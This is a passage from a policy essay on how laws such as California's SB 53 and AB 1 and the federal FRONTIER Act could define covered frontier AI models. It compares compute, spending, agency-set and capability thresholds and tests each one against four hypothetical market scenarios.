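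Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight if internal processes fail. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. The comparison with banks is persuasive for a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks, but less so for an open-weight model, which its developer no longer controls once people download it.

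A company could try to evade the rule by dividing its research spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few large developers an attempt would be easy to spot. A more serious objection is that a company well behind the frontier may build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, but they argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own. For now, Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds combined with other measures.

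A spending threshold also goes out of date, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need updating much less often than a compute threshold. A company that spends $130 million this year and doubles its budget each year will pass $1 billion in three years.

Legislators have mostly used money thresholds alongside compute thresholds, not in place of them. The sponsors of California's SB 53 raised the revenue test for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may need further legislation.

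AB 1 would replace the revenue test with a threshold of $100 million a year in frontier research spending. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says companies spending this much have the resources to meet the strongest requirements.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House, uses both kinds of test. To count as a large frontier developer, a company must have trained a model above 10^26 and, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The spending requirement averages about $333 million a year, which is between AB 1's figure and the one in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample. Because a company must meet all three conditions, a laboratory with huge investments and almost no revenue would not count as large.

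The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, avoids this problem by applying to companies that meet any two of four conditions: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products.

### An agency's number with a purpose clause

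The last alternative is a number that an agency revises within limits set by the legislature. The legislature states in a purpose clause which models the number should cover. It could also limit how much the number changes at each revision, for example to a factor of ten.

Whether the number in the definition should go up or down can depend on the definition's purpose. SB 53 requires the state's yearly review to consider how to keep the definition applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". After a large advance at the frontier, that purpose is a reason to raise the number and stop covering older models. The U.S. House of Representatives bill is instead meant to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. Under that purpose, G should stay covered for as long as it is dangerous.

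The same bill, however, lets the responsible official raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official must take better algorithms into account, even though these may be a reason to lower a compute threshold. If a model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP turned out to be as dangerous as G, the official would have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold from 10^26.

The limit does reassure small companies that an agency will not extend the law to them. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a clause that might give similar reassurance without ruling out a lower number. It would require the regulator to exclude models that it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk" to public health and safety.

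The other drawback is delay. The House bill requires a review at least every two years, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. If two and a half years passed between one threshold and the next, the largest training run could grow 32-fold at the growth rate Heim and Koessler give.

### Compute or capability as the first test

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argues that regulators need a cheap way to choose which models to test, and that simple compute thresholds provide one. If a law depended directly on dangerous abilities, every developer would have to run expensive tests to find out whether it was covered. Start-ups would suffer most, and thousands of the tests would be on obviously harmless models. Transformer proposes using compute to decide which models developers must test,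 then restricting only those with worrying results. If models just above the threshold proved safe, the government could raise it.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* agrees that a threshold should lead to closer scrutiny and not settle the matter by itself. It also describes tiered systems, in which smaller models face only light requirements and larger ones need a safety plan or a permit. Some specialised models would escape even a low general threshold. For example, when researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules instead, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The paper therefore discusses separate, lower thresholds for fields such as biology.

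Transformer's case relied on the observation that the best language models had consistently used the most training compute. That was reasonable in 2024, but Anthropic has since advanced the frontier with models trained using fewer than 10^26 operations. A compute filter can still work if its threshold is low enough, but this would lead to more unnecessary tests.

The Center for Data Innovation instead wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities that could cause mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Under a fixed compute threshold, two equally capable models may face different rules, because a developer can distill a large model into a small one, or remove parts of it, and keep much of its ability at a fraction of the compute. The threshold also covers more and more ordinary models, whose developers have to pay for audits and reports that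 do little for safety. A single, regularly updated definition might also keep state and federal laws from diverging.

This kind of definition would keep a dangerous model in scope after a better one appeared. But the Center for Data Innovation also wants the category to stay relatively small. If fifty companies learn to build models that can attack a power grid, the agency will have to choose between covering all of them and keeping the list short.

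Ball and Ramakrishnan also note that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring them under the law. A compute filter reduces this problem by requiring capability tests before anyone knows the results, which is a good argument for filtering by compute first and capability second.

### Four events

The alternatives differ most when something unexpected happens. Suppose that F, G and H can all give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and consider four separate events in the invented market:

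- **Leap:** H appears with 5 × 10^28 FLOP, more than ten times G's compute.
- **Plateau:** The frontier stops advancing for three years while smaller developers catch up.
- **Efficiency gain:** F matches G with only 7 × 10^25 FLOP.
- **Open-weight copy:** A small company spends $5 million and 10^24 FLOP to train J on G's answers. J can give the same help with a weapon, and anyone can download it.

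The relative band covers models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute. The agency's threshold starts at 10^26 and is meant to cover dangerous models.

| Rule | Leap: does it still cover G? | Plateau: does the list grow? | Efficiency gain: does it cover F? | Open-weight copy: does it cover J? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely relative band | No | Yes | No | No |
| Performance of a 10^26 model in 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if F's performance was foreseeable | Unclear |
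| Band *or* dangerous ability | Yes | Yes | Yes, after testing | Yes, after testing |
| Band *and* dangerous ability | No | Yes, but only with dangerous models | No | No |
| Band, until a regulator releases the model | Yes | Yes, unless releases keep pace | No | No |
| Novelty test | Yes, until regulators understand it | No, it shrinks | Only if its abilities are still unfamiliar | Probably not |
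| Developer spends over $1 billion a year | Yes, while its developer spends that much | Only if more companies spend that much | Only if its developer spends that much | No |
| Agency's number with a purpose clause | Yes | Yes, until the agency raises the number | Only if the agency can and does lower the number | No |

The dated benchmark gives an unclear result for J because SB 1047's wording depended on what one could expect from a model's training compute. Nobody would expect much from 10^24 FLOP, but J's developer knew it was copying G. J might also do poorly on general benchmarks while being very good at biology.

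During a plateau, the novelty test is the only rule that shortens the list, since regulators keep learning about models whose abilities no longer change. The test works badly for J for the same reason. By the time somebody copies G, regulators may know its abilities well, so J would count as familiar even though users can remove its safeguards. A drafter could treat the publication of a model's weights as new in itself. The U.S. House of Representatives bill similarly lists publication among the changes that can require a fresh risk assessment, but only for models that already count as frontier models.

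An agency could in theory lower its threshold far enough to cover J, but a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would also cover many harmless models.

Only the rule that covers a model solely because it has a dangerous ability clearly applies to J, and even then the tests have to come before the release. A small company may not know that it has to test anything, and once people have downloaded J, a fine will not remove their copies. It may be more effective to require G's developer to detect customers who are collecting G's answers to train a copy, and to protect G's weights from theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan also recommend massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient if dangerous models spread widely, since a power grid would then have to withstand attacks from models that no developer controls.
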